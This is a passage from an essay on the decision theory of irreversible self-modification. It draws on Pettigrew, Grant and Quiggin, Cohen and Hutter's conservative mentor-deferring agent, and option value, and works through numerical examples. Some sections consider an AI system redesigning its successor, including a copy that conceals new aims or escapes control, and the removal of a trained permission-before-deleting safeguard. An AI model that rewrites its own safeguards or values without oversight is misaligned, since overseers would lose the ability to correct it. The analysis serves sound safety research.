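Steele and Stefánsson propose that the agent defer only to more enlightened versions of itself. If a transformation might produce either an enlightened self or simply a different one, the agent should base its values on the enlightened possibilities and ignore the rest. They think anyone can assign at least a small probability to becoming more enlightened. The policy works best where the later self plainly knows more, as when a blind person gains sight and can judge what seeing is like. It also gives the agent a reason to disregard a later self that is merely contented.

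This approach gives its worst result because the agent has to judge which future selves are "enlightened" by its present standards. A bigot could classify every future self without his prejudice as corrupted, and so defer only to selves who agreed with him. There may also be no suitable self to defer to. If the agent could understand the outcome only through a change that also altered its ends, the self with greater awareness and the same ends would be imaginary, and the agent could not find out what that self would think.

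Pettigrew, who treats a person as a collective of selves, gives both judges a vote. In LSE's *Dementia, decision making and changing selves*, he compares the present self to the head of a university department, a post that rotates among colleagues. The head may give some extra weight to her own projects but owes something to everyone else's. The value used for the decision is a weighted average:

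U = α₁ × U₁ + … + αₙ × Uₙ

U₁ to Uₙ are the values that the successive selves in a possible life would give to that life, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. The agent averages only these values and uses its present probabilities, because all its selves share the aim of getting the facts right and its present beliefs are its best attempt at that.

An agent can partly choose how much weight to give the values of its past, present and future selves. In Pettigrew's view, it owes every self some weight unless that self's values are morally abhorrent, and it may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices benefit it. It may give less weight to selves with whom it shares few memories or values.

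In his main example, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and taking a conservation job. She values conservation work at 6 and would continue to do so. She values police work at 2, but if she joined the police, she would grow into the role and value it at 18. She should join if her future self's values get more than a quarter of the weight. The method is at its best here, because it gives her present values considerable weight without letting them rule out a life she would come to love.

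The method does worst when an agent can raise its score by changing its values instead of its circumstances. Pettigrew shows that, with equal weights, someone in an oppressive society should sometimes learn to like the oppression even when she could reduce it. Giving the redesigned agent less weight only raises the value it must place on the unknown outcome to make the redesign worth choosing. In the table, where that agent has a quarter of the weight, a value of 150 is not enough, but any value above 710 is. Pettigrew replies that a self's weight should shrink as its values move away from the present ones. This helps only if the weight shrinks fast enough. If it fell only from a quarter to a fifth, a value above 950 would still make the redesign worth choosing.

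Pettigrew's example of adopting a girl called Sophie shows a further obstacle for an agent with a "??" in its table. If the outcome is described only as "I become Sophie's parent", adopting is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. If he divides that outcome by whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, adopting is worth 0, because he expects his liking for each temperament to follow his changing guesses about which one she has. The ranking reverses although nothing in the world is different. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that any of his selves will ever care about. An agent that cannot describe an outcome at all cannot do this. His method is designed for changing values and assumes a degree of awareness of possible outcomes that a radical self-modifier lacks.

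The remaining option is to judge by present values alone. Villiger reports Yoaav Isaacs's argument that standard decision theory already does this, and some formal models of self-modifying machines assume it too. The option is most plausible when the agent would see the change as a betrayal. Pettigrew retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. Because he expects to lose his ideals with age, he signs the estates over to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to release him from the commitment. Many readers think she should keep the promise even when he later begs her to break it.

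In *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens take over the minds and bodies of sleeping people (*Truly Human Enhancement*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Agar (2018) similarly argues, in *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, that we should not welcome this even if we were convinced that life as a pod alien would be full of very positive experiences.

An agent who judges by its present values can still have reason to change. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and saw no reason to learn to like it, since he would then end up eating it. The joke works because he presumably cares about enjoying his food, which already gives him a reason to learn to like broccoli. People can also want better values than they have. Pettigrew's character Giang, for example, values seriousness but wishes he valued it a little less. Judging by present values has its worst result when an agent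 has cruel or narrow values and no wish for better ones. Such an agent will rightly, by its own standards, refuse every change that would improve it.

An agent cannot judge an unknown outcome by its present values until it learns more about that outcome. In practice, then, judging by present values and deferring to a more aware self lead to the same choice as long as greater awareness doesn't change the agent's ends. Judging by present ends with greater awareness is the most defensible starting point for an irreversible redesign, because it rules out approval that the redesign itself would produce. However, an agent that follows this standard will mistake some real improvements for corruption.

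### A series of small changes

An agent might reach a radical redesign through many modest ones. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a version of Gandhi who can earn a fortune by taking pills, each of which makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. He would accept being 95% as reluctant as he is now, so he plans to take five. But the 95% Gandhi is just as willing to lose another five points, and so is the 90% Gandhi after him. Each self approves of the next, yet the series ends with a murderer whom the original Gandhi would have refused to become.

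Pettigrew's weights offer less protection against a series of gradual changes than against a single large one. A self with very different values gets little weight, but each self in a gradual series has values close to those of the one before. Deferring to enlightened selves has a related weakness, because each self decides whether its successor is enlightened and small mistakes accumulate. If each of twenty steps had an independent 95% chance of leaving the agent's judgement sound, the chance that all of them did would be about 36%.

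Judging by present values protects an agent only if the agent considers the whole series of pills before taking the first. Gandhi could decline the first pill, though he would give up a great deal of money to avoid a negligible change. Or he could fix a stopping point in advance and give a friend his most valuable possessions, to be destroyed if he takes a sixth pill. The limit of five is arbitrary, and after five pills Gandhi would like to move it to ten, so it works only because the friend has not taken the pills.

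However, the first self's refusal is not decisive evidence against the outcome of a series of modifications. IEET, a technology-ethics institute, discusses an example that Agar takes from Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*. Anaplian grows up in a patriarchal society with sixteenth-century technology, then undergoes a series of radical enhancements. She cares less and less about who she was, and her background may give her good reason to. Agar thinks enhancement on this scale would produce the same detachment even in someone whose past deserved her loyalty. If so, Anaplian's detachment is no more informative than the contented agent's approval.

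### Telling understanding from a change of values

Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish an Anaplian, who has learned something, from a Gandhi, who has only been altered. One is whether the changed agent can still tell good outcomes from bad ones. If it highly rates outcomes that both selves can describe and that the earlier self considered terrible, and can point to no new fact about them, its values have probably changed. If it still rates the hoped-for result at 80 and the disappointing one at 30, its surprising rating of the unknown outcome deserves more trust.

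Greater understanding should also show in matters that do not depend on values. An agent that has gained better concepts ought to predict events more accurately, including events its earlier self can check. Better predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent could become a better forecaster while losing its old goals.

A more direct method is to give the new concepts to an otherwise unchanged agent. If this agent comes to share the changed agent's verdict, awareness of the concepts was enough to produce it. Agreement among several agents that began with different values would be stronger evidence of this. If the unchanged agents do not come to share the verdict, the result is harder to interpret, since they may not have understood the concepts.

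The vasectomy case also gives a reason not to assume that the later self is better informed. An agent can lose knowledge as well as gain it when it changes, and forgetting why it cared about something does not show that it was wrong to care.

All this evidence concerns what the changed agent knows and leaves open whether its ends are better. Pettigrew asks which values anyone could use to judge that, the old or the new. An agent that notices a conflict among its values can improve them by its own standards. If two sets of ends are each internally consistent, facts alone may not settle which is better.

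The first agent to face an irreversible redesign may have none of this evidence when it has to choose. If it can only put the chance of a favourable verdict from its more aware self between 0.4 and 0.8, the redesign could be worth anything from 34 to 66, and the agent cannot decide whether to stay as it is by deferring to that self.

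## Rules of caution and the presumption for the existing design

An agent that cannot estimate the value of the unknown, and has no better-informed self to consult, can still follow a rule. The economists Grant and Quiggin propose that the agent first sort its options by whether they might have unforeseen consequences, then use ordinary decision theory to choose among options of the same kind. They wanted to make sense of the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental policy that society should guard against a possible harm before scientists have fully established its causes.

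### Sorting options before comparing them

Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, start with a range of foreseen consequences, from a worst to a best. They add two unforeseen ones, a bad one below the range and a good one above it. Every ordinary state comes in two versions, one that rules out surprises and one that allows them. The agent has no idea how likely the second version is. Its preferences then meet four conditions:

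1. If an option has no unforeseen consequences, the agent looks at what it would yield in each ordinary state with and without a surprise, puts a value on that range, and averages over the states. When a surprise would make no difference, this is just expected utility.
2. Any option that might have the bad unforeseen consequence ranks below the certainty of the worst foreseen one.
3. Any option that might have the good unforeseen consequence, and could not have the bad one, ranks above the certainty of the best foreseen one.
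4. To compare two options in the same group, the agent replaces the bad unforeseen consequence with the worst foreseen one and the good with the best, then proceeds as in the first condition.

The second condition is very strong. It puts any option open to both good and bad surprises in the lowest group, however good the good surprise might be, unless the agent regards the bad one as negligible.

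In the running case, the foreseen values run from 30 to 80. Suppose a bad surprise is possible whatever else happens, and the agent values a range at its midpoint. Without a surprise, the redesign yields 80 with probability 0.7 and 30 with probability 0.3. With a surprise, it yields the bad unforeseen consequence, which the agent replaces with 30. The redesign therefore has a 0.7 probability of the range 30 to 80, whose midpoint is 55, and a 0.3 probability of 30 with or without a surprise. The average is 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 30 = 47.5. To put the redesign in the lowest group, the agent subtracts 50, the difference between the best and worst foreseen values, and gets −2.5. Staying has no surprises in this version of the case, so it keeps its value of 50.

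The agent would even prefer a guaranteed disappointment, worth 30, to the redesign. An expected utility maximiser with a 0.20 chance of the unknown outcome would agree only if u were below −110. If the chance were 0.01, u would have to be below −3,435, and if it were one in a million, below about −35 million. Grant and Quiggin's agent has the same preference at all three probabilities because it does not use them in its calculation.

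That is easier to defend if the agent cannot say how likely a surprise is, as the model assumes. But most agents know something about this. A person can tell that a mild stimulant is less likely than a rebuilt brain to bring an unimagined result, and a rule that puts both in the lowest group ignores that knowledge.

### Plans with a fallback

Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, present their rule as a heuristic for people who know that their lists of possibilities are incomplete, not as a theory of perfect rationality. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will make poorly understood options look better than they are, and a cautious rule can correct for this. Someone who has often discovered possibilities she had overlooked has reason to think she is still missing some.

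An agent cannot show that a rule of caution is worthwhile by calculating only with the possibilities she has listed, since no rule can do better on that list than maximising expected utility. Grant and Quiggin instead ask how well the rule would do as judged by an observer who knows every possibility.

Their example is a decision-maker considering a project; the numbers here are invented. The project's benefits are worth 10. She knows of a 0.2 chance of damage costing 20, so she expects a net gain of 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. The project also has a 0.4 chance of carrying a hazard she hasn't thought of, which would raise the cost of the damage to 100 and turn the expected gain into an expected loss of 10. A study costing 1 would reveal the hazard.

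| Her rule | What she does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility on her own list | Approve without a study | −0.4 |
| Avoid every plan open to bad surprises | Reject without a study | 0 |
| Allow such a plan if it has a fallback | Study, then approve only if no serious hazard appears | 2.6 |

With the first rule she skips the study, because nothing on her list could change her mind. The second is Grant and Quiggin's strong form of the precautionary principle, which applies whenever a surprise-free option exists. It excludes even the study, since a study that uncovered the hazard would leave her worse off by its cost. Grant and Quiggin find this result somewhat perverse, and they propose the third rule as a replacement. It admits a risky plan if she can add a fallback that meets this condition:

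foreseen gain − cost of the fallback if nothing goes wrong > most she can lose if something does

Here 6 − 1 = 5, which is more than 1. Grant and Quiggin prove that the modified rule does better than the strong one whenever a bad surprise is less likely than not. In their proof, the gain is larger and more likely than the loss, so the average must be positive.

Their result about the strong form is less impressive. It shows that the strong form beats maximising on an incomplete list exactly when maximising would do worse than the surprise-free option. This is nearly true by definition, and someone with an incomplete list can't use it to find out whether she is in such a case.

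The modified rule suits the running case better than the strong one. When nothing unforeseen happens, the redesign is worth 65 on average, 15 more than staying. Suppose the agent could first redesign a copy of itself, which would reduce its payoff by 3. The foreseen gain would then be 12, and the agent could lose at most 3. The modified rule permits this plan but does not give the value of the trial. It also assumes that the trial will reveal any surprise before the agent commits itself, and that the possible loss is limited. A radical redesign could violate the first assumption if the copy concealed its new aims, and the second if the agent lost control of the copy.

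Grant and Quiggin also consider decisions in which one party proposes a project and another decides whether to approve it. The proponent gets the benefits while others bear the damage, so he has little reason to look for hazards. If the regulator rejects every project that might bring bad surprises, the proponent can win approval only by paying for a study. This rule places the burden of proof on the party that wants the change. People could apply a similar rule to an AI system that proposes its own successor, provided they can check the system's study.

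### When staying the same is also risky

Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection to the precautionary principle. In a 2003 passage that Grant and Quiggin quote, he writes that it "threatens to be paralyzing, forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Every option carries some risk, so a rule against risk would exclude them all.

Grant and Quiggin reply that their rule permits any number of risks the agent understands, and applies only when some option is free of bad surprises. Quiggin (2013), in *Carbon pricing and the precautionary principle*, adds that this option need not be inaction. He applies the rule to climate change, where continuing as before could bring severe and unpredictable results, while the cost of cutting emissions is much better understood. He estimates that halving energy demand would cost about 3% of national income, or roughly a year's growth.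 The cautious choice is therefore to cut emissions, even though this changes the economy more. He also prefers a target low enough that emergency measures could still help if the climate reacted unexpectedly badly.

This is a good answer for climate policy, but it shows how much the rule depends on finding a surprise-free option. In the running case, staying was only assumed to be surprise-free. If staying might also have the bad unforeseen consequence, it joins the redesign in the lowest group. Its range is then 30 to 50, with a midpoint of 40, and subtracting 50 gives −10. The redesign scores −2.5, so the agent should now choose the redesign. The same holds if the agent values every range at some other fixed weighted average of its two ends, except that the options tie when all the weight is on the worst end. Even a tiny chance of a surprise while staying would reverse the recommendation,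 because the model treats tiny chances the same as large ones.

An agent could avoid the reversal by treating surprises as negligible in its present life but not in the redesign. This may be reasonable for a healthy forty-year-old, who has forty years of evidence about her present mind and none about the new one, but it is less reasonable for someone with a progressive brain disease.

The rule also assumes that surprises are mostly bad. Grant and Quiggin limit this assumption to "domains of unfavorable surprises", such as poorly understood environmental and health risks, and contrast them with scientific research, where the purpose is to discover something unexpected. Steele and Stefánsson find even these categories too broad and want narrower comparisons. A radical redesign resembles both a medical intervention and a research project, so an agent would need some reason beyond Grant and Quiggin's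 categories to expect mostly bad surprises from it.

### A pessimistic learning agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build caution into a reinforcement learning agent and prove what it achieves. The agent starts with a long, possibly infinite, list of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. It gives each model a probability and revises these by Bayes' rule. It also has a mentor, who may be a human or a program already known to be safe. At each step it does the following:

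1. It collects the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
2. For each possible plan, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of the collected models predicts, and it picks the plan for which this worst case is best.
3. It samples one world-model and one guess about how the mentor behaves, and estimates what the mentor would earn.
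4. If that estimate exceeds the worst case of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it acts on its plan.

The threshold β determines how pessimistic the agent is. Suppose that staying is worth 50 in every model, while a redesign is worth 65 in a model with probability 0.97 and nothing in another with probability 0.03. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first model and chooses the redesign, but if β is 0.98, it has to include the second model as well, and it stays.

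Cohen and Hutter's main theorem is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero forever. As long as the event has not occurred, no observation can tell the two worlds apart, so the imaginary one keeps a constant share of the real one's probability. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the imaginary world among its models. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that it respects the precedent for its whole life is at least

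1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model of the world, and c is the ratio of the imaginary world's initial probability to w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.9999999. A period in which the mentor makes all the choices can raise w and so make the requirement less extreme.

This approach improves on a list of forbidden actions because the designers do not need to define the bad event, or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost never needs to ask for help. It can also do better. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

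Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that no computer could run the agent with a rich set of models, and that they prove only what happens in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes. They also cite earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The guarantee has two further limits for self-modification. First, it covers good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented redesign would avoid even a great improvement unless the mentor did it first. Second, the agent must be able to represent the event. The "unknown unknowns" in the title are unknown to the designers, but the agent's models must include the true world and a version in which the event ends all reward. The agent may not know which possibilities matter, but it is not unaware of them in the sense meant by "??" in the running case. If it lacked the concepts to represent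 an event, it could not assign the corresponding model any probability, and the proof would not cover that event.

### Why the present design is as it is

One reason to expect surprises from a redesign to be bad is that the present design already works well. Most random changes to a working engine make it worse. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) apply this idea to the human body and brain, which are far more complex than anything engineers have built. Even medicine, which only tries to restore normal function, often does harm, and they cite estimates that medical treatment causes 2 to 4% of deaths in the United States.

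Bostrom and Sandberg ask why humans have not already evolved to have a proposed change if it would be an improvement. They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge. A good answer removes one reason to doubt the change. If nobody can find an answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of answer.

The trade-offs that shaped the brain may have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it uses around 60%. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could be fatal. In a rich country today, a person with such a brain would only have to eat more. A treatment that increased mental energy but burned more calories would therefore meet the challenge. A drug that reduced the need for sleep might not, because sleep has other functions that scientists don't understand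 well.

People may also want something that natural selection did not favour. Suppose a drug made people more compassionate. Selection could easily have produced the same effect, so greater compassion presumably reduced our ancestors' chances of leaving descendants. They might have spared enemies who later returned, or helped strangers who never helped them back. Many people today would accept or even welcome these consequences.

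Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement. One copy of the sickle-cell gene gives some protection against malaria, but two copies cause a dangerous anaemia, so it would be best for everyone in a malarial region to have exactly one. But when two people with one copy each have a child, there is a 1/4 chance that the child has two copies and a 1/4 chance that it has none. Selection cannot prevent this because of the way genes are inherited, but parents could by screening their embryos.

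The challenge can justify caution about a modification but cannot settle whether to make it, and Bostrom and Sandberg present it as an addition to clinical trials. Their 2023 update, written with a third author, mentions mice that scientists had engineered to have better memories. The mice were also more sensitive to pain, which could help explain why ordinary mice do not have such memories.

In the running case, an unanswered challenge would be a reason to raise the probability of the unknown outcome or to lower its value. If the probability rose from 0.20 to 0.30, u would have to be above 15 instead of −10 for the redesign to be worthwhile. But an agent cannot ask why it never evolved a trait that it cannot describe, so the challenge applies only to traits it can name. It can still ask why it has the features that the redesign would remove, and whether it understands what they do. This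 question is more useful for radical changes, although it does not help the agent foresee harms that come entirely from what is new.

### Testing for a bias towards the status quo

A preference for the present design can also be a mistake. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About 90% kept what they had. The students may have grown fond of their gifts, but fondness is a less likely explanation for the results of a survey of Californian electricity customers. One group had very reliable service, and the other had cheaper, less reliable service. In the first group, 60.2% preferred to keep their service at its existing price, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper one. In the second, 58.3% preferred their own service, and 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

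Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even by a medically safe method. They would ask her whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is better than any nearby level in either direction. Few levels can have this property, so she should explain why the present one does.

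There may be a good reason to keep an existing design. Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution may have found the best ratio of heart size to body size, and that making everyone four inches taller might not be worth the cost of new clothes and buildings. They add a second test to deal with such costs. In this test, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everyone's brain, and a permanent gene therapy can exactly offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. But the result is the same as if people had used the therapy with no poison in the water, so anyone who wouldn't add poison should not object to using the therapy without it.

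Both tests are persuasive for modest changes in something that comes in degrees. Bostrom and Ord say that the first is less conclusive when the change is very large. Clarke (2016) argues that the first test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they overlook a way of meeting its burden of proof.

The tests work less well when nobody can describe the outcome. An AI system that might gain concepts it now lacks has no obvious opposite change to compare. It could imagine losing some of its present concepts, but it would understand that loss fairly well, so disliking it would not show that its doubts about the gain were biased. The story of the poison also becomes less convincing. If the poison's disappearance would turn everyone into something they could not describe, it would no longer seem absurd to keep a little in the water while they investigated.

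Bostrom and Ord reply to the argument from risk that surprises can be good as well as bad. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music, poetry or modern medicine. The example is a fair warning against assuming that everything unforeseen is harmful, which Grant and Quiggin's strongest rule can lead an agent to assume. It is weaker evidence that an unforeseeable change will be good, because modern humans judge the change by tastes that it helped to produce, much as vampires approve of being vampires. The tribe might have cared more about an end to predators than about poetry. Medicine is a better example of a benefit the tribe would have valued, because early hominins presumably also disliked pain and the death of their young.

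All that remains of the reversal test is the requirement that an agent that would refuse every redesign, whatever its likely benefits, explain what makes its present design special. Ignorance of the outcome can be part of the explanation, but Bostrom and Ord are right that ignorance favours keeping the present design only if the expected harm of changing it outweighs the expected benefit. In the running case, the agent would have to show that u is below −10.

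### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that later generations inherit. It is a human counterpart to designing a successor, since the people who decide are not the ones who will live with the result. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. Many countries prohibit the practice. The organisers of an international summit in 2023 concluded that it was not yet acceptable, and in 2025 several organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

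He Jiankui had tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which most strains of HIV rely on to enter human cells. The evolutionary challenge is to explain why most people have a working copy. Part of the explanation is that HIV has infected humans for only about a century, so the trade-off has changed. But the working gene also seems to help the body resist West Nile virus, so losing it has a drawback. About one in a hundred people of northern European descent lack a working copy, which provides some evidence about the effects of losing it. He's edits did not exactly reproduce that natural variant, so this evidence applied to the twins only indirectly.

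Correcting a mutation that causes a severe disease is easier to justify. The edit would give the child the version of the gene that most people already have, and the challenge does not apply to a design with such a long record. The remaining danger is that the editing could accidentally alter other parts of the genome. The reversal test does not address this danger, because Bostrom and Ord assume that the method is safe.

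Grant and Quiggin's rules favor the alternatives to editing embryos. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened and choose one without it. Screening has risks too, but doctors understand them much better than the risks of editing, so it is the closest to a surprise-free option. The case for editing is strongest for the few couples whose embryos would all have the disease. Even for them, a fallback is hard to find. Researchers can study edited embryos in the laboratory, but some effects may appear only in a living person, perhaps decades later, when they may already have children. Editing a patient's body cells limits the loss much better because it does not affect descendants.

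### Designs that came from training

An AI system's design comes partly from its engineers and partly from training, which repeatedly adjusts the system's internal settings to improve its score on some objective. Anyone who proposes a redesign can ask a version of Bostrom and Sandberg's question: if the change would be an improvement, why did the engineers and training not already produce it?

A change to a trained AI system could improve on its existing design for the same three kinds of reason that a change to an evolved organism could, and these reasons are often easier to find. The trade-offs may have changed because computing power is cheaper, or because people now use the system for tasks that were rare in training. The training objective may have been only a rough substitute for what anyone wanted. And training that adjusts settings within a fixed architecture cannot discover a better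 architecture. The fact that training produced a feature is therefore weaker evidence in its favour than a long evolutionary history would be.

The evidence is also weaker because training tests a system only on what the objective measures. Bostrom and Sandberg say that humans adapted over at least 200,000 years to an ancestral environment in which a serious flaw in any part of the body could prevent an individual from having descendants. In training, a feature that affects the score under ordinary conditions has been through a demanding test, but one that matters only in rare emergencies may never have affected the score, so its present design could be good or bad by chance.

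The presumption for the existing design is strongest for features that someone chose deliberately. If engineers trained a system to ask for permission before deleting files, that feature may lower its score on speed tests, and a redesign aimed at speed would probably remove it. Unlike evolved features, engineered ones can come with a record of why they were chosen, and a system planning its successor could consult that record or ask the engineers. If there is no record, the system can sometimes find out what a feature does by removing it from a copy of itself, which nobody could ethically do with a person.

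The presumption is weakest for the system's values. The fact that training produced a value does not show that the value is good, and a system with bad values should not keep them merely because they are its own. But this does not give the system a general licence to change its values. It would have to choose the replacements using its current values, and a flaw in those could carry over into its successor.

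## What delay, trial and reversal are worth

So far the agent in the running case has had to accept the redesign or refuse it for good. Many agents can also wait for better evidence, or try a change and reverse it if it turns out badly. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value. Economists worked out how to calculate it in the 1970s, while studying whether to build on wilderness and run roads through forests.

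### Irreversible choices when information will arrive

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that someone could develop now or later but could never restore. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give a simple version of the model with two periods. Development in the first period brings a known benefit B. In the second period, developed land yields a gain G with probability p or a loss L with probability 1 − p. An owner who waits gives up B, finds out whether the land would yield a gain or a loss, and develops it only if it would yield a gain:

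Develop now = B + p × G − (1 − p) × L

Wait = p × G

Waiting is better if B, what the owner gives up by waiting, is less than (1 − p) × L, the expected loss that waiting lets her avoid. The possible gain G doesn't affect the timing because she collects it whether or not she waits.

An owner who ignores that she will learn something replaces the uncertain second period with its average and so undervalues waiting. The amount she leaves out is called quasi-option value, which Fisher and Hanemann define as the value of waiting for someone who can use the coming information, minus its value for someone who cannot. It is never negative, but acting now can still be better, because B may be larger than the loss that waiting avoids. Arrow and Fisher made the same point in their original paper, writing that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the decision-maker then weighs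 against the costs as usual.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result from a plan for a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if she is indifferent to risk. Option value therefore follows from ordinary expected utility once the agent accounts for its later choices, and it requires no dislike of the unknown, unlike the rules of caution that Grant and Quiggin propose.

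Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, gives the example of a project that costs 500 and brings in 200 at once. Later it brings in either 1,000 or nothing, with equal chances, and the investor discounts later sums by dividing them by 1.1. Investing now is worth −500 + 200 + 500/1.1, or about 155. If she waits until she knows the result and invests only if it is good, waiting is worth (0.5 × 500)/1.1, or about 227. She should wait, although investing now would also make money on average. If the immediate income were 280 instead of 200, investing now would be worth about 235 and would be the better choice.

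Treich adds that if the investor could recover her outlay, she should invest first and withdraw if the news is bad. With a full refund in the second period, that plan would be worth about 382. The prospect of learning is then a reason to try the project at once, because she can undo the investment.

These models make strong assumptions. The owner of the land can list everything she might learn and give each possibility a probability. Her information arrives whether or not she acts, and she will judge it by her current values. She may not know whether the plants on her land have medical uses, but she has thought of the question. An agent with "??" in its decision table does not know which questions waiting might answer.

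### Wanting flexibility for reasons one cannot name

The economist David Kreps modeled an agent in that position as choosing a set of options now and picking one of them later, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps 1979). Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain the idea with a diner who must choose a menu today for a dinner several months away. If she knows what she will want, a menu with fish and steak is worth no more to her than a menu with only the dish she will prefer. If she strictly prefers a menu with both dishes to a menu with either one alone, she must think she could end up preferring either dish.

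Kreps assumes that the diner can rank all possible menus consistently and that an extra dish never makes a menu worse. He also assumes that if a dish adds nothing to one menu, it adds nothing to a longer menu that includes the first. He proves that she then chooses as if she valued each menu M by this formula:

V(M) = max U(b, s₁) + … + max U(b, sₙ)

Each s is a possible later preference, U(b, s) is the value of dish b under that preference, and each "max" is the value of the best dish on the menu under that preference. Kreps derives the possible preferences from the diner's choices between menus, so nobody has to give her a list of them.

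Kreps (1992), in *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies*, applied this idea to events that an agent cannot foresee. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, explain how it applies. Suppose an agent lists every situation she can think of and could bind herself to a particular act in each. If she believed that her descriptions were complete, she would lose nothing by binding herself. If she still wants room to choose within a situation she has listed, she must expect it to contain something she has not described, so her wish for flexibility is evidence that she knows her foresight is limited.

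This result matters more for radical self-modification than those of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, because the agent only has to say what it will be able to do afterwards, not what it might discover. The agent in the running case cannot describe the outcome under "??", but it can describe two acts that might follow the redesign, keeping the new design and undoing it. When it supposes that the unknown outcome might be worth 150 or −250, it does what Dekel and his co-authors call replacing unforeseen events with foreseen payoffs.

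The assumption that an extra option never hurts can rank two menus only when one contains the other. A reversible redesign adds the option to undo the change, so it is at least as good as an irreversible one if it has no added drawbacks. If undoing is certain to work and has no drawbacks, the reversible redesign also offers everything that staying the same does. But staying the same and an irreversible redesign each offer something the other doesn't, and a redesigned agent might have many options that the present agent lacks. The theorem therefore provides no general argument for staying the same.

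It also does not measure how much flexibility is worth. Suppose a diner cares only about how many of three dishes are on the menu. Her choices fit one set of later preferences under which menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3, and a completely different set under which they are worth 3, 5 and 6. An observer therefore cannot tell from her choices how many surprises she allows for. Dekel and colleagues remove most of this ambiguity by letting menus include lotteries, but they leave open whether the agent really foresees her possible payoffs or only acts as if she did. In their earlier survey, they say it seems unreasonable to assume that an agent correctly anticipates how good the unforeseen will be. The same doubt applies to the figures of 150 and −250.

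The assumption that an extra option never hurts can also fail. An agent may want a shorter menu because she fears temptation, a commitment will influence other people, or a long menu is hard to think about. A redesign adds another difficulty, because the redesigned agent picks from the menu. Kreps's formula selects the best option according to the agent's later preferences. If the redesign produced those preferences, the redesigned agent may happily keep a life that the present agent would value at −250, and the option to undo the change is then worth nothing to the present agent.

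### A trial of the redesign

When the agent thought its more aware self was equally likely to value the unknown outcome at 150 or −250, the irreversible redesign was worth 42, less than the 50 for staying unchanged.

Now suppose the agent can try the redesign without losing anything in the process. The trial shows how the redesign turns out, someone with the agent's present values decides whether to keep it, and undoing it always restores a life worth 50.

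| Result of the trial | Probability | Value if kept | Best response | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as hoped | 0.56 | 80 | Keep | 44.8 |
| Disappoints | 0.24 | 30 | Undo | 12 |
| "??", turns out well | 0.10 | 150 | Keep | 15 |
| "??", turns out badly | 0.10 | −250 | Undo | 5 |

The contributions add up to 76.8, which is 26.8 more than staying is worth. The agent should therefore be willing to give up as much as 26.8 in value for such a trial. Waiting would also be worth 76.8 if it involved no loss and revealed the result in advance, because the agent would then choose the redesign only in the two cases where it would have kept it after a trial.

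Undoing the redesign improves two of the four results. It raises the value of disappointment from 30 to 50, which adds 0.24 × 20 = 4.8, and the value of the bad unknown outcome from −250 to 50, which adds 0.10 × 300 = 30. The trial is therefore worth 34.8 more than the irreversible redesign.

Reversal may fail, however. Let r be the probability that it succeeds when the agent's present values call for it, and suppose that the agent is otherwise stuck with the result. The two results worth keeping still contribute 44.8 + 15 = 59.8. The other two contribute:

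Disappointment: 0.24 × (50r + 30 × (1 − r)) = 7.2 + 4.8r

Bad unknown outcome: 0.10 × (50r − 250 × (1 − r)) = −25 + 30r

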